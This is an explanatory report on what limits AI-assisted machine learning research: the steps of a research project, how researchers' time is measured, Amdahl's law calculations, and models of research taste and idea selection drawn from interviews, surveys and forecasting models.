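# Ideas or experiments: what limits AI-assisted machine learning research, and how acceleration would show

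## The steps of a machine learning project and what makes one the bottleneck

Machine learning research is the search for better ways to build, train and test AI models. Most of it is experimental. Researchers think of a change to a model or its training, write code for it, run the code on expensive chips and compare the result with what they had before. Since 2025, a growing part of that code has come from language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many of these researchers are trying to improve language models, so better models could speed up the work that produces the next ones.

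How much AI speeds up machine learning research depends on what was limiting the research before. Making code easier to write should help a field a lot if it lacked people to write code, but less, and possibly very little, if it lacked good ideas, chips, or people to check results.

Coding agents made code easy to produce. With an early chatbot, a programmer asked for a snippet, copied it into a file, ran it and fixed whatever broke. A coding agent is a language model that does all of this itself. It receives a task in plain words, reads the project's files, edits them, runs the result, reads the error messages and tries again, often over hundreds of steps. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Claude's developer, Anthropic, dates the snippet-copying period to 2023 to 2025 and describes current agents as able to hand hours of work to other agents.

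### One project, step by step

Suppose a researcher wants a language model to handle long documents with less computation. The model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, its attention mechanism computes a weight for every earlier token, then mixes in information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. The number of weights grows roughly with the square of the text's length. A document of 100,000 tokens needs about 5 billion weights in every copy of the mechanism, and a large model has many copies.

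Sparse attention computes only some of those weights. In a sliding window version, each token draws only on, say, the 4,000 tokens just before it, which cuts the count to about 400 million. That is more than a twelvefold reduction on paper, but the model may get worse at something that matters.

Somebody first has to decide that this question is worth weeks of work that could instead go into better training data. The researcher reads what others have tried and settles on a hypothesis, for example that a model with sliding windows in most of its layers will answer questions about long documents as well as the original does. To plan the experiment, she picks a model size, a baseline, a training length and a set of tests, and decides in advance how large a drop would count as a failure. If two identical training runs with different random starting points differ by one point on a test, she can't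 distinguish a half-point drop from random variation, so she may need several runs of each version. From here on, "idea generation" means all of this work (choosing questions, forming hypotheses, proposing what to try).

To build the prototype, she next writes the windowed attention, swaps it into the existing code, loads an already trained model, and trains it a little further so that it can adjust. *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), a set of interviews for the research institute Epoch AI, used nearly the same task as a test case, and one interviewee proposed splitting it into about 15 smaller steps.

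The first version rarely works. Some bugs crash the program or make it run out of memory. Bugs that produce no error message are worse. For example, an off-by-one error might let each token draw on the next one, which the model is supposed to predict. Training then appears to go very well, but the result is worthless.

Once the code seems right, she launches the runs, watches for failing machines and restarts whatever has crashed. Her runs use experimental compute, the computing power used for trials rather than for the final training of a model that a company releases. Inference compute is the power used to run a finished model, including a coding agent. Writers on this subject do not always distinguish the two. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for instance, uses "compute" alone to mean the power that runs automated researchers, and does not include limits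 on experimental compute in its model.

Writing code, debugging it, and launching and monitoring runs together make up execution. (The labels vary. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, file writing and debugging code under "designing experiments", which a newcomer could easily take for planning.)

Analysis then means interpreting the results and deciding whether they support the hypothesis. Suppose the average score holds up, but scores fall on questions that require combining two facts from distant parts of a document. The window may be too short, the code may have a bug, the test may be badly built, or it may have too few such questions to tell. Each of these is a new hypothesis that needs its own small experiment, with its own code and bugs. Owen describes the workflow as recursive, since a surprise at any step can start a new loop inside the current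 one. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) note in *AI for Auto-Research* that a critical peer review can also send a finished paper back for more experiments.

A real version of this project went much the same way, at a far larger scale. *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* (MiniMax, 2025), published in October 2025, explains why the Chinese AI company MiniMax used full attention in its M2 model. The account comes from Haohai Sun, who led the model's initial training. According to Sun, an earlier model had saved computation by combining full attention with linear attention, which requires computation only in proportion to the length of the text. This mixture looked as good as full attention on the standard tests of the day and in the company's small trial models. At larger scale, it was clearly worse at reasoning that takes several connected steps. The team built a substitute test for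 that weakness and improved the mixture until it seemed to catch up, but had not run the experiments needed to show whether the test would still be informative at even larger scales.

MiniMax also tried sliding windows, by converting a model partway through its training, but performance fell noticeably as texts grew longer. Sun's explanation is that the parts of the model that fetch information from far back in a text form early, and later training can hardly change them. VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* reported that the company was still bringing sparse attention back in M2's successor.

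### Three meanings of "bottleneck"

People asked which of these steps was the bottleneck often answer different questions. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the small sliding-window project takes 20 working days: two for choosing the question and planning, four for the prototype, seven for debugging, two for launching and watching runs, and five for analysis.

"Bottleneck" can mean the step that takes the most hours, which here is debugging, at 35 per cent of the time. A time share can refer to either the researcher's hours or the project's calendar time. If the runs wait three weeks for available chips while she works on something else, running takes up most of the calendar time but very little of her working time.

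People also use "bottleneck" for the step whose quality decides whether the project succeeds. In this project that step is planning, especially the choice of tests. A researcher who tests only single-fact questions will wrongly conclude that the sliding window does no harm, even if her code is perfect. If she includes questions that join distant facts, she will find the problem, and thinking of them may take her only ten minutes. Choosing the right tests takes research taste, the ability to tell before testing which ideas or next steps are likely to work out. Research taste matters enormously, but using it takes little time. More planning time would not necessarily help, since a second day spent on a plan that is already good adds little.

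In the economist's sense, the bottleneck is the input that would add the most output if there were more of it. In the sliding-window project, that could well be experimental compute. MiniMax's trouble appeared only at a larger scale, and a researcher with a few chips cannot run experiments at that scale, however well she plans and however quickly she debugs. With ten times the chips, she could run the comparison on a bigger model and repeat it enough times to trust the result.

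So debugging takes the most time, the plan determines the outcome, and more chips would add the most progress. From here on, this report uses "bottleneck" as economists do, for the input or step whose expansion would raise research output most. This is the meaning that matters for predicting the effects of making code easier to produce. If programming fills most of a researcher's week, that shows its share of the time, but it isn't enough on its own to show that programming is the bottleneck.

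The usual measure of a bottleneck in this sense is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one per cent and the others stay fixed. For an output Y and an input X, it equals (∂Y/∂X) × (X/Y). To use invented figures again, if the elasticity of research output were 0.5 for experimental compute and 0.1 for programming effort, then 10 per cent more compute would raise output by about 5 per cent, and 10 per cent more programming effort would raise it by about 1 per cent.

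*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) measures research output by improvements in algorithmic efficiency, which is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method reaches the same level with half the compute, efficiency has doubled. This measure leaves out a good deal, including research that makes models safer or easier to understand, but it specifies the output that the elasticities refer to.

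Elasticities also change. Cunningham and colleagues stress that whether an input becomes a bottleneck depends on how well other inputs can substitute for it. If a clever researcher can learn from ten small runs what others learn from one large run, a shortage of chips slows her down without stopping her. But if some facts show up only in large runs, cleverness can't replace the chips, and each additional hour of programming is worth less. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats this degree of substitution between thinking and computing as the central unknown. The bottleneck probably also depends on who runs the project, since a doctoral student with eight chips and a company with a hundred thousand can be short of different things on the same sliding-window project.

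Some researchers share this confusion. Sun writes that "the real bottleneck is the limitations of evaluation", and he seems to mean two things. Evaluation was the step whose quality mattered most, because whether the team drew the right conclusion depended on the tests. But he also says that harder tasks take far more experimental compute before a test gives a statistically clear signal, so part of what he describes as a shortage of good tests is a shortage of compute.

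### Four accounts of what sets the pace

If a coding agent cut the sliding-window researcher's eleven days of writing and debugging to one, her uplift on this project would be large. Uplift is the ratio of what a person produces with AI to what the same person would produce without it. It is hard to measure, partly because it depends on which projects are counted. When Anthropic polled its research staff, it asked how much they produced with its newest model compared with no AI, on the kinds of project they would have done anyway. This excludes side jobs that people take on only because they have agents. Uplift also depends on the unit of output, since someone who produces three times as much code has not necessarily produced three times as many findings.

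The researcher now has ten free days. What she can do with them depends on which account of research is right.

On the execution account, researchers have more ideas worth trying than time to try them. Anthropic leans toward this view, arguing in its essay that ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, faster coding should speed research up nearly in proportion to the time it saves, because the researcher can spend the ten days saved on another project about as good as the first.

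Others hold that ideas and research taste limit how fast research moves. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that the field was leaving an "age of scaling" for another age of research. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) summarises his view that making models another hundred times larger would make a difference but would not transform what they can do. On this view, a researcher has already used her best idea, and easier coding helps her test her second-best idea quickly.

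Computing power is the bottleneck if every project is already waiting for chips. An agent that writes experiments faster then makes the queue longer without increasing the number of experiments that finish. Faster coding would help mainly by making each run use less computing power, or by catching a bug before the run has wasted a week of computing time. It could even hurt a little, since the agents need chips too.

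On the last account, people cannot check the work fast enough. Kong and colleagues argue that AI systems produce research materials faster than anyone can verify them, and Anthropic says human code review has already limited its work. One of Owen's interviewees said that when an agent reports that a new design failed, it is hard to tell whether the design was bad or the agent made a mistake in building it. When code takes little effort to write, the researcher spends her ten days reading and checking instead. If she skips the checking, she gets more results but can trust fewer of them.

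More than one of these accounts can be true at once, and which ones are true can change over time. Under Amdahl's law, the steps that aren't accelerated limit how much the whole process can speed up, so even if execution is the bottleneck, it stops being one once it is fast enough. The bottlenecks also affect one another. A researcher who can test all fifteen of her ideas has less need of the taste to pick the best one, so fast execution can partly make up for mediocre judgment. But she needs enough chips to run fifteen experiments and someone with time to read the results.

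## Recording where researchers' time goes

Real researchers seldom keep an exact timesheet like the one invented for the sliding-window project, so most of what outsiders know about their working weeks comes from asking them.

### Before coding agents

Owen published his interviews in August 2024, when AI help with programming was still mostly code completion and chatbots. He interviewed eight people for an hour each and asked them to describe a typical day. Four had experience developing large language models at leading companies or in open-source projects. The others worked on improving trained models, on new designs and algorithms, or on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Two of the eight were graduate students, and two were mainly managers.

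All eight described engineering and debugging as important and slow. Six stressed the importance of planning and forming hypotheses, but their descriptions suggested to Owen that this work is quick. One of them pointed out that a researcher who picks an uninteresting topic at the start is stuck with it for the rest of the project. So for most of these people, as in the sliding-window project, success depended largely on work that took up little of their time.

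The few percentages given in the interviews vary widely. One participant guessed that debugging takes about 70 per cent of coding time, "if everything after the time it doesn't work counts as debugging". Another, who had spent at least a month writing variants of sparse attention, said an agent that could run well-defined experiments would automate 60 per cent of their time. A more sceptical participant thought the same agent would save "hours or days in a multi-month project". Owen calls such figures approximate and speculative, and an average of eight of them would mean very little.

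Some of the spread comes from seniority. More senior participants spent less time on engineering because they had moved towards managing the people who do it. A laboratory that counts its team leads will therefore report a lower coding share than one that counts only the people who run experiments.

The size of the experiments matters too. People who worked with small models barely mentioned running experiments as a separate task, but two participants with large training jobs described it as a burden. One kept a spreadsheet of every planned experiment and when it was due to run, and the other had to make sure that machine failures didn't stop runs partway through.

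In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five current or former employees of leading AI companies gave a reason for this difference. A small experiment needs little computing power, so most of the effort goes into coding it. Before a large experiment starts, researchers have usually used smaller trials to remove most of the bugs, so what remains is a long and expensive run. Two people at the same company could therefore disagree about what slows research down while each accurately describes their own work.

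Faster coding would let researchers run many more small experiments, but these can't always replace large ones. One interviewee gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. It works on GPT-3, a large OpenAI model from 2020, but may not work on the much smaller GPT-2.

Forethought also asked the five how much faster the experimental part of a project would go if no experiment ever had a bug. One said 5 per cent faster, another 30 per cent faster, a third 1.5 to 2 times as fast, and the other two 2 to 5 times. These answers imply very different amounts of time lost to bugs, but the five may have partly disagreed about what counts as a bug. They noted that the term could include a confused question, where the code works but the researcher realises only from the results that the experiment was misguided. The question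 was part of a larger thought experiment in which every employee had 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Even then, the five expected AI progress to be only about 2 to 20 times faster overall, and most of them said the main constraint would be how long experiments take to run. Forethought found the five through its professional contacts, and considers them most representative of researchers who already expect fast progress.

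One of Owen's participants raised the deeper problem that coding time may not be separable from thinking time. This person argued that when you do something new, writing the code yourself forces you to see every decision in it, and that you need to remember those decisions when something goes wrong. The sliding-window researcher, for instance, has to decide which layers keep full attention. If scores later drop on questions that join distant facts, she may suspect that choice at once, while a colleague who received finished code from an agent might not know that anyone had made it.

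The objection is plausible for new methods but much weaker for a script that launches 40 runs or draws a chart, and plenty of research code is like that. Only two of the eight participants worried about losing familiarity with the details, and most expected their work to speed up considerably if agents could implement experiments.

### After agents began writing the code

*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) is the fullest public account of the change. In August 2025 the company surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and analysed 200,000 transcripts from Claude Code, its coding agent.

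For almost every type of task, respondents reported, on average, spending a little less time and producing a good deal more. Some people saved a lot of time, while others spent significantly more on tasks where Claude helped, because they had to clean up its code or work out what it did. One person estimated that their job had shifted "70%+" towards reviewing and revising code. Some respondents kept several copies of Claude running at once.

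Anthropic could not tell whether the saved time went into more engineering, other work, checking Claude's output, or time away from work. This is a large gap for anyone looking for the bottleneck, because spending the saved time on a new hypothesis suggests a different bottleneck from spending it reading an agent's code.

Respondents also estimated that 27 per cent of their Claude-assisted work would not have happened without Claude. Extra work like this can hide a speedup in records of how researchers divide their time. If a researcher used to build one prototype in four days and now builds four, her timesheet looks the same even though execution is four times as fast.

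The transcripts don't rely on memory, but they record sessions with Claude Code rather than how staff spend their time. Between February and August 2025, the share of transcripts in which people used Claude Code to build new features rose from 14.3 to 36.9 per cent, and the share for designing or planning code rose from 1.0 to 9.9 per cent. The rise in planning sessions could equally mean that staff were spending more time on planning or that they were handing over planning they used to do themselves. In the same period, the average number of human messages per transcript fell from 6.2 to 4.1, but this is weak evidence of how long people spent reading between messages.

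The respondents were volunteers answering their employer's questions about its own product, under their own names. The models of August 2025 were also far weaker than those of late 2026. The remark about human code review in Anthropic's June 2026 essay is consistent with the drift towards reviewing but includes no figures for hours spent.

More recent figures either are not specific to researchers at AI companies or rest on assumptions. Anthropic reports in a 2026 study of Claude Code sessions that users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, but that average covers all users, few of whom are researchers at AI companies. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, assumes in a July calculation of researcher uplift that researchers spend roughly half their time coding, which it describes as roughly a median.

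No frontier laboratory (a company that trains the most capable models) appears to have published measurements of how its researchers divide their time. A survey or diary study from 2026 may exist, but the easily found public evidence consists of interviews, self-reports and records of tool use.

Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, claimed in a widely discussed 2024 paper to have measured such a shift at a materials laboratory. According to him, AI had taken over much of the idea generation and left scientists to judge its suggestions. In *Assuring an accurate research record* (May 2025), MIT said it had no confidence in the paper's data or findings and asked for its withdrawal, so the paper is not usable as evidence.

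### How to keep the record

Owen recommended measuring time use by screen recording or something similar. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed software that uses a language model to sort whatever is on a researcher's screen into categories. Eight of these cover ordinary research work, such as writing and debugging code, running experiments, analysing results, reading papers and attending meetings. Three more cover directing AI coding assistants, reviewing what they produce, and debugging their behaviour. A company would then report the mean and median share of time for each category and track them over the years. If hours moved from the ordinary categories to the AI ones, Chan and colleagues would take that as strong evidence of automation.

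Somebody still has to write the software, and staff may object to a program that watches their screens. A company may also hesitate because a detailed breakdown of researchers' time could show competitors what the company is working on.

Even if the software were perfect, the person setting it up would have to make several choices. The table shows the results, in percentages, of counting the same 20-day sliding-window project in four ways.

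| Way of counting | Ideas | Writing and debugging | Running | Analysis | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours worked, with the original labels | 10 | 55 | 10 | 25 | 0 |
| Three debugging days moved to analysis | 10 | 40 | 10 | 40 | 0 |
| Three days of thinking moved to ideas | 25 | 50 | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| Calendar time, with a three-week queue for chips | 6 | 31 | 6 | 14 | 43 |

The second row depends on what counts as debugging. Suppose the researcher spends three days hunting for an error in her code, then discovers that the code was right and the test was badly built. Those days could be recorded as debugging, based on what she was doing, or as analysis, based on what she learned. Either label is defensible, but coding takes up more than half of the project under the first and well under half under the second. Whoever keeps the record should write a rule for such cases, with examples,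 before tracking starts.

Agents also make some hours hard to classify. Chan and colleagues count reading an agent's analysis of results as reviewing AI output. A researcher who switches from studying results herself to studying them through an agent's summary would therefore appear to do less analysis, though she may be doing as much as before. It would be safer to give each hour two labels, one for the step of the project and one for whether AI was involved.

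In calendar time, waiting becomes the largest item, and coding falls to less than a third. Screen tracking alone would miss the waiting, since nothing happens on her screen while a job sits in a queue. The software that assigns jobs to chips usually logs when each job entered the queue, started and stopped, so a laboratory can combine those logs with the tracked hours.

But most researchers would not sit idle for three weeks. Suppose she has a second project of the same size. She spends 13 days planning, building and debugging the sliding window, then works on the other project while the sliding-window experiments queue for 15 days. After that she needs seven days to run and analyse those experiments, and five more to finish the other project. She completes both projects in 40 working days with no idle days, although the sliding-window project was in the queue for 43 per cent of its duration.

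Without the queue, the sliding-window result would arrive on day 20 instead of day 35, but she would still need 40 days for both projects. The queue delays one result by 15 days without reducing her output, as long as she has another project worth doing that doesn't depend on that result. The long wait appears in a record of the project's calendar but not in a record of her hours, so a laboratory that keeps only one of these records will probably misjudge how much the queue matters.

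With agents, one researcher can run several projects at once. If four agents work for an hour while she reads a paper, the agents do four hours of work during one hour of her time. Tracking software would log an hour of reading. If she switches between the agents every few minutes instead, the software has to divide the hour among four projects, and small errors in the split will add up over a month.

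The choice between mean and median matters because researchers differ widely. In a team of five who spend 70, 60, 50, 10 and 0 per cent of their time on code, the last two being managers, the median is 50 per cent and the mean is 38. Medians for separate categories also may not add up to 100 per cent, so readers can't treat them as a typical researcher's week. Chan and colleagues warn that if the company moves people from one type of project to another, all the shares may change for reasons unrelated to AI.

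### Why time on ideas comes out too low

Owen found that forming hypotheses is quick, but he says it is unclear how to specify the time it takes, because it overlaps with designing experiments and studying other people's work. His participants' descriptions suggest that it is quick only in the sense that researchers spend little time on it alone.

The categories that Chan and colleagues propose would further split up the time spent on ideas. Formulating hypotheses shares a category with designing experiments, while reading papers and attending meetings have their own categories. A researcher who gets an idea from a paper, discusses it with a colleague over coffee and works out the details at home would log only some reading and perhaps a meeting. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that software can't record the thinking people do outside the office or measure how much mental effort an hour took.

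In the table's third row, the researcher spends one of her debugging days and two of her analysis days working out new explanations and deciding what to try next. Counting those days as idea generation raises its share from 10 to 25 per cent, though her work is the same. Seven of Owen's eight participants also mentioned studying other work, usually at the start of a project, and the invented timesheet has no line for that.

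Better records could show how researchers spent part of this time. The software might ask them a few times a day what question they were trying to answer, and dated notes recording when each hypothesis first came up would show how many arose during debugging. Some of the overlap would remain, because a person reading an error message can be fixing code and revising a theory at the same time.

Having an agent write the code may then remove some of the thinking along with the typing. One Anthropic employee said that debugging a hard problem by hand means reading a lot of code that turns out to be irrelevant, while "building a model of how the system works", and that there was much less of that now. A colleague had the opposite experience, learning faster because they could test more ideas. Both effects could be real, and a timesheet would record the same saved hours either way. If a researcher's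 coding hours include thinking that she will still have to do at another time, an estimate like METR's half of the week overstates how much of her time a coding agent can free.

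## Calculating what faster execution gains and when ideas become the limit

Amdahl's law gives a first estimate of how much more productive a researcher becomes when part of her work speeds up. If half of her work becomes ten times faster, she becomes about 1.8 times as productive. The computer designer Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the parts of a program that can run side by side, so the remaining parts soon limit the program's overall speed. The same arithmetic applies to any job whose steps follow one another.

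### Amdahl's law

Take a project that used to last one unit of time. If a step took a share p of that time and becomes s times as fast, it now takes p/s. Adding up the steps gives the new duration, and dividing the old duration by the new one gives the speed-up:

speed-up = 1 / (p₁/s₁ + p₂/s₂ + p₃/s₃ + …)

Suppose ideas take 10 per cent of a project's time, coding 50, running experiments 20 and analysis 20. If coding becomes ten times faster, the project takes 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.55 of its old time, a speed-up of about 1.8. Even instant coding would only double the speed. If coding, running and analysis all become ten times faster, the total falls to 0.19 and the speed-up is about 5.3. Further gains in those three steps can bring the speed-up close to 10 but not past it, because ideas still take a tenth of the original time.

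| Share of the project's current time (%, rounded) | Ideas | Coding | Running | Analysis | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 50 | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| Coding ten times faster | 18 | 9 | 36 | 36 | 1.8 |
| Everything except ideas ten times faster | 53 | 26 | 11 | 11 | 5.3 |

These shares are also elasticities. Making a step 1 per cent faster shortens the project by about 1 per cent multiplied by the step's current share of the total time. So if Amdahl's law describes a project correctly, the step that takes the most time is the bottleneck in the economist's sense. Coding is the bottleneck at the start, with an elasticity of 0.5. After the tenfold improvement its elasticity is only 0.09, and running and analysis tie for the largest. Ideas take the largest share only once coding is more than five times as fast and running and analysis are each more than twice as fast.

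The ceiling on the speedup depends heavily on the share of time spent on ideas, which is hard to measure. In the sliding-window timesheet, relabelling three days raised that share from 10 to 25 per cent. If the true share is 25 per cent and AI can't help with any of that work, the ceiling is a fourfold speedup instead of a tenfold one.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses a simplified version of the law. It assumes that AI takes over a fraction f of research tasks and does them in negligible time, which gives a speed-up of 1/(1 − f). METR put f between 0.25 and 0.5 in January 2026, for a speed-up between 1.33 and 2, and described its inputs as educated guesses. It also suggests asking laboratory employees for their uplift and calculating f from the answer. A reported uplift of 2 would imply that the employee had handed half of the work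 to AI. This inference depends on the law's assumptions, several of which fail in ordinary research.

### What the law leaves out

Amdahl's law describes how long a single project takes, but a researcher with several projects is limited by her own hours. If the 20 per cent spent on running is all machine time, a 100-hour project that used to take 80 of her hours takes 35 once coding is ten times faster. She can finish about 2.3 times as many projects, although each result arrives only 1.8 times as fast. She also needs enough chips for 2.3 times as many runs.

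Agents also do work that nobody would have done by hand. Suppose a researcher spends half her project time coding, and AI makes coding ten times faster. If she writes the same code as before, the project goes 1.8 times as fast. Suppose instead that she has an agent write four times as much code, adding charts, extra tests and a page that tracks every run. The project now takes 70 per cent of its old time, a speed-up of 1.4. Doing all of this by hand would have taken 2.5 times as long as the old project, so comparing the same work with and without AI gives an uplift of 3.6. She presumably thinks the extras are worth at least the time they added, since she could have skipped them. They are probably not worth the time they would have taken by hand, or she would already have been making them. A fair figure is between 1.8 and 3.6, and better timekeeping wouldn't narrow that range, because the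 right figure depends on what the extras are worth.

The remaining steps can change too. If the researcher has to read code she didn't write, analysis might take twice as long. The project then takes 75 per cent of its old time, so coding ten times faster has made the whole project 1.3 times faster.

Cheap code can also replace work elsewhere. An agent might write a program that checks every run for known faults, which saves time on analysis. METR leaves out all such substitution, to be conservative. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published the AI 2027 scenario, allows for a little of it among coding tasks in its own model of AI research. If the same degree of substitution applied across the whole invented project, the formula would become:

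speed-up = (p₁ × s₁^(−2/3) + p₂ × s₂^(−2/3) + …)^(−3/2)

Coding ten times faster would then give a speedup of 2.1 instead of 1.8, but the ceiling that ideas impose would rise from 10 to about 32. The assumption matters much more once AI does nearly all of the work than while it does half, so long-range forecasts built on Amdahl's law deserve much less trust than estimates of what coding agents do today.

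### Choosing among ideas of unknown quality

The law also treats all projects as equally valuable. But a sensible researcher tests her most promising ideas first, so she expects less from each additional test. The model below is this report's own and illustrates the effect with invented inputs.

A team has n ideas. The true quality of each, Q, follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so roughly one idea in 44 scores above 2. Before testing anything, the researchers give each idea a forecast F on the same scale. The correlation ρ between forecast and quality measures their research taste:

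Q = ρF + √(1 − ρ²) × ε

Here ε is random noise on the same scale and represents the part of an idea's quality that nobody could predict. The forecasts are worthless at ρ = 0 and make testing unnecessary at ρ = 1. The team tests the k ideas with the highest forecasts, learns their true quality and keeps the best one.

If the forecasts are worthless, the team is testing k ideas at random. The expected quality of the best one is

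m(k) = ∫ x × k × φ(x) × Φ(x)^(k−1) dx

where φ is the height of the bell curve at x and Φ is the area under it to the left of x. This gives 1.54 for 10 tests, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. The gains shrink quickly because each new test has to beat the best of all the earlier ones.

If the forecasts contain some information, the expected result is approximately

best ≈ ρ × a + √(1 − ρ²(1 − v)) × m(k)

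where a is the average forecast among the tested ideas and v is the variance of those forecasts. For the top 10 of 100 ideas, a is about 1.73 and v about 0.17. With a correlation of 0.3, the result is 0.3 × 1.73 + 0.96 × 1.54, or about 2.0 standard deviations above an average idea.

| Ideas | Tests | Best result at ρ = 0 | At ρ = 0.3 | At ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
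| 100 | 30 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 3.2 |

A team with 100 ideas, 10 tests and a correlation of 0.3 can raise its result from 2.0 to 2.3 by tripling its tests, doubling the correlation, or finding ten times as many ideas. Once it has tested all 100 ideas, its result is 2.5 whatever the correlation, and more execution adds nothing. The team then needs more ideas to do better, and with 1,000 ideas and 100 tests it reaches 2.9.

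We can calculate the number of tests with Amdahl's law. Suppose the team used to run 10 a year. If coding becomes ten times faster, the team can run 18, and the best result improves from 2.0 to 2.2 standard deviations. If everything except coming up with ideas becomes ten times faster, the team can run 53 tests, more than five times the original number, but the best result only reaches 2.4, a gain of less than half a standard deviation.

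The value of that gain depends on how much ideas differ in payoff. If the logarithm of an idea's payoff follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, moving from 2.0 to 2.4 multiplies the typical payoff of the best idea by about 1.5. If a few ideas are worth vastly more than the rest, as many people believe of research, extra tests are worth more than the bell curve suggests. They are also worth more when findings can be combined. The model counts only the best idea, but a team that finds three unrelated ways to save computation can often use all three.

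The model overstates the benefit of testing because it assumes that a test reveals an idea's true quality. Real tests are noisy, and the idea with the best result is often partly lucky. If test results correlate 0.8 with true quality and the team picks the highest score, testing all 100 ideas yields an idea of quality 0.8 × 2.5, or 2.0, which ten exact tests would have matched. A team that speeds up its experiments by skipping repeat runs can therefore lose the whole gain.

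Researchers also learn from the experiments they run. *You can't skip exploration*, an essay on experimentation and research, divides research production into throughput, the choice of informative experiments, and the amount of general insight drawn from each one. The selection model leaves out insight. A researcher who has seen ten ideas fail may better predict whether the eleventh will work, so faster execution could improve taste as well as compensate for the lack of it. Her taste would improve only if she still studied the results closely enough to learn from them.

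### When ideas become the limit

People who say that ideas limit research may mean that there are too few ideas or that nobody can tell which ones are good. In the selection model, these problems have different remedies. Having too few ideas limits a team that can test nearly everything on its list. If the list is long and the team can run few tests, poor judgment about which ideas to test becomes a problem. A better forecast gains a team 0.3 standard deviations if it can test 10 of its 100 ideas, and nothing if it can test them all.

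Many new ideas come from experiments. If the average test suggests more than one new idea worth testing, the list of ideas grows as the team works through it, and faster execution also produces ideas faster. This resembles the recursive workflow that Owen described. Below one new idea per test, the list eventually runs out unless ideas arrive from elsewhere. Owen's interviewees were speaking when coding was still slow, however, and ideas that are worth testing when there is little else to do may have little value.

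Follow-up ideas also tend to resemble the ideas they came from, and near-copies add little. If a list of 100 contains ten different ideas in ten wordings each, the expected best from testing all 100 is 1.5, the same as from testing ten. More realistically, suppose the qualities of any two ideas on the list have correlation r, because one person or one language model produced them from the same starting point. The expected best of n tested ideas then falls from m(n) to √(1 − r) × m(n). At r = 0.5, testing 100 ideas gives about 1.8, the same as testing 16 independent ones. Testing 1,000 gives 2.3, which is still less than 100 independent ideas would give. A language model that writes a thousand proposals overnight may therefore relieve a shortage of ideas much less than a thousand independent proposals would. How much less depends on how alike its proposals are, which experiments would have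 to measure.

*Does AI speed up research?*, by Iyer and a co-author, describes a similar model by METR researchers Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty, in which an agent that improves algorithms is like a robot that picks every apple up to a certain height. The robot may find low apples that people missed, but sending it round the tree again gains little. As of March 2026, agents seemed able to find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of professional work, but running them twice did not produce two weeks' worth.

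Iyer and the co-author conclude from this and other evidence that research taste is the main bottleneck, since AI helps least with it. The apple model supports a weaker claim, since an agent that misses the high apples might be unable to tell which branches to try, or unable to carry out a difficult change once someone has suggested it. The stage where AI helps least is also not necessarily the bottleneck. If AI speeds up only coding in the invented project, running and analysis each take twice as much of the remaining time as ideas do.

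Poor research taste matters most when something other than coding limits the number of experiments. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* quotes AI 2027's argument that without better selection of experiments, progress would "hit sharply diminishing returns due to hardware and latency bottlenecks". If a laboratory has only enough chips for ten large experiments this year, faster coding won't let it run more, and the main thing its researchers can still improve is which ten they choose.

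Finally, good ideas may get harder to find because researchers have already used the easy ones. Economists often describe this with an equation from Charles Jones, which METR, the AI Futures Project and Cunningham and colleagues all use in some form:

growth in S per year = R × S^(1 − β)

Here S is algorithmic efficiency and R is research effort, which combines people's work, AI's work and computing power. Dividing both sides by S gives a percentage growth rate of R × S^(−β). Each time efficiency doubles, maintaining that growth rate therefore takes 2^β times as much effort. METR's range for β, from 0.3 to 1, means 23 to 100 per cent more effort per doubling. Under this equation, a one-off doubling of research effort doubles the growth rate at first, but the benefit fades as the easy improvements run out.

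The forecasting model behind AI 2027 overlooked this effect. It implicitly assumed that permanently doubling research effort would permanently double the growth rate, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project's account of its revised model. Correcting this assumption, together with lowering the estimates of how much AI would help before it could automate coding, delayed the predicted arrival of a superhuman coder by about two years.

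### How the AI Futures Project models research taste

The revised model keeps coding and taste apart. Coding labour and experimental compute together determine experiment throughput, roughly the number of experiments that a project can get through. The model then multiplies:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Coding labour has strongly diminishing returns even before compute becomes the limit. Under the default settings, ten times as much coding labour counts as only about three times as much, because many people or agents working in parallel can't replace one working quickly. Further improvements in coding matter less and less because the project runs short of experimental compute.

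The AI Futures Project defines research taste more broadly than this report has so far. Its definition includes setting research directions and choosing experiments, but also learning from experiments, which this report counts as analysis. Its model measures taste by the value a researcher gets from each experiment. By default, the top researcher in a group of a thousand gets 3.7 times as much as the median researcher. This number is hard to check, and the AI Futures Project says that much of the model's input is intuitive guesswork.

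*Pseudocode for the model*, an unsigned and undated draft, simulates how taste might produce that value. It starts with 10,000 possible experiments. A team with taste T draws T of them at random and does the one with the highest expected gain in algorithmic efficiency per week of work. The team can run at most three experiments at once, so faster coding can't start a fourth while three are running.

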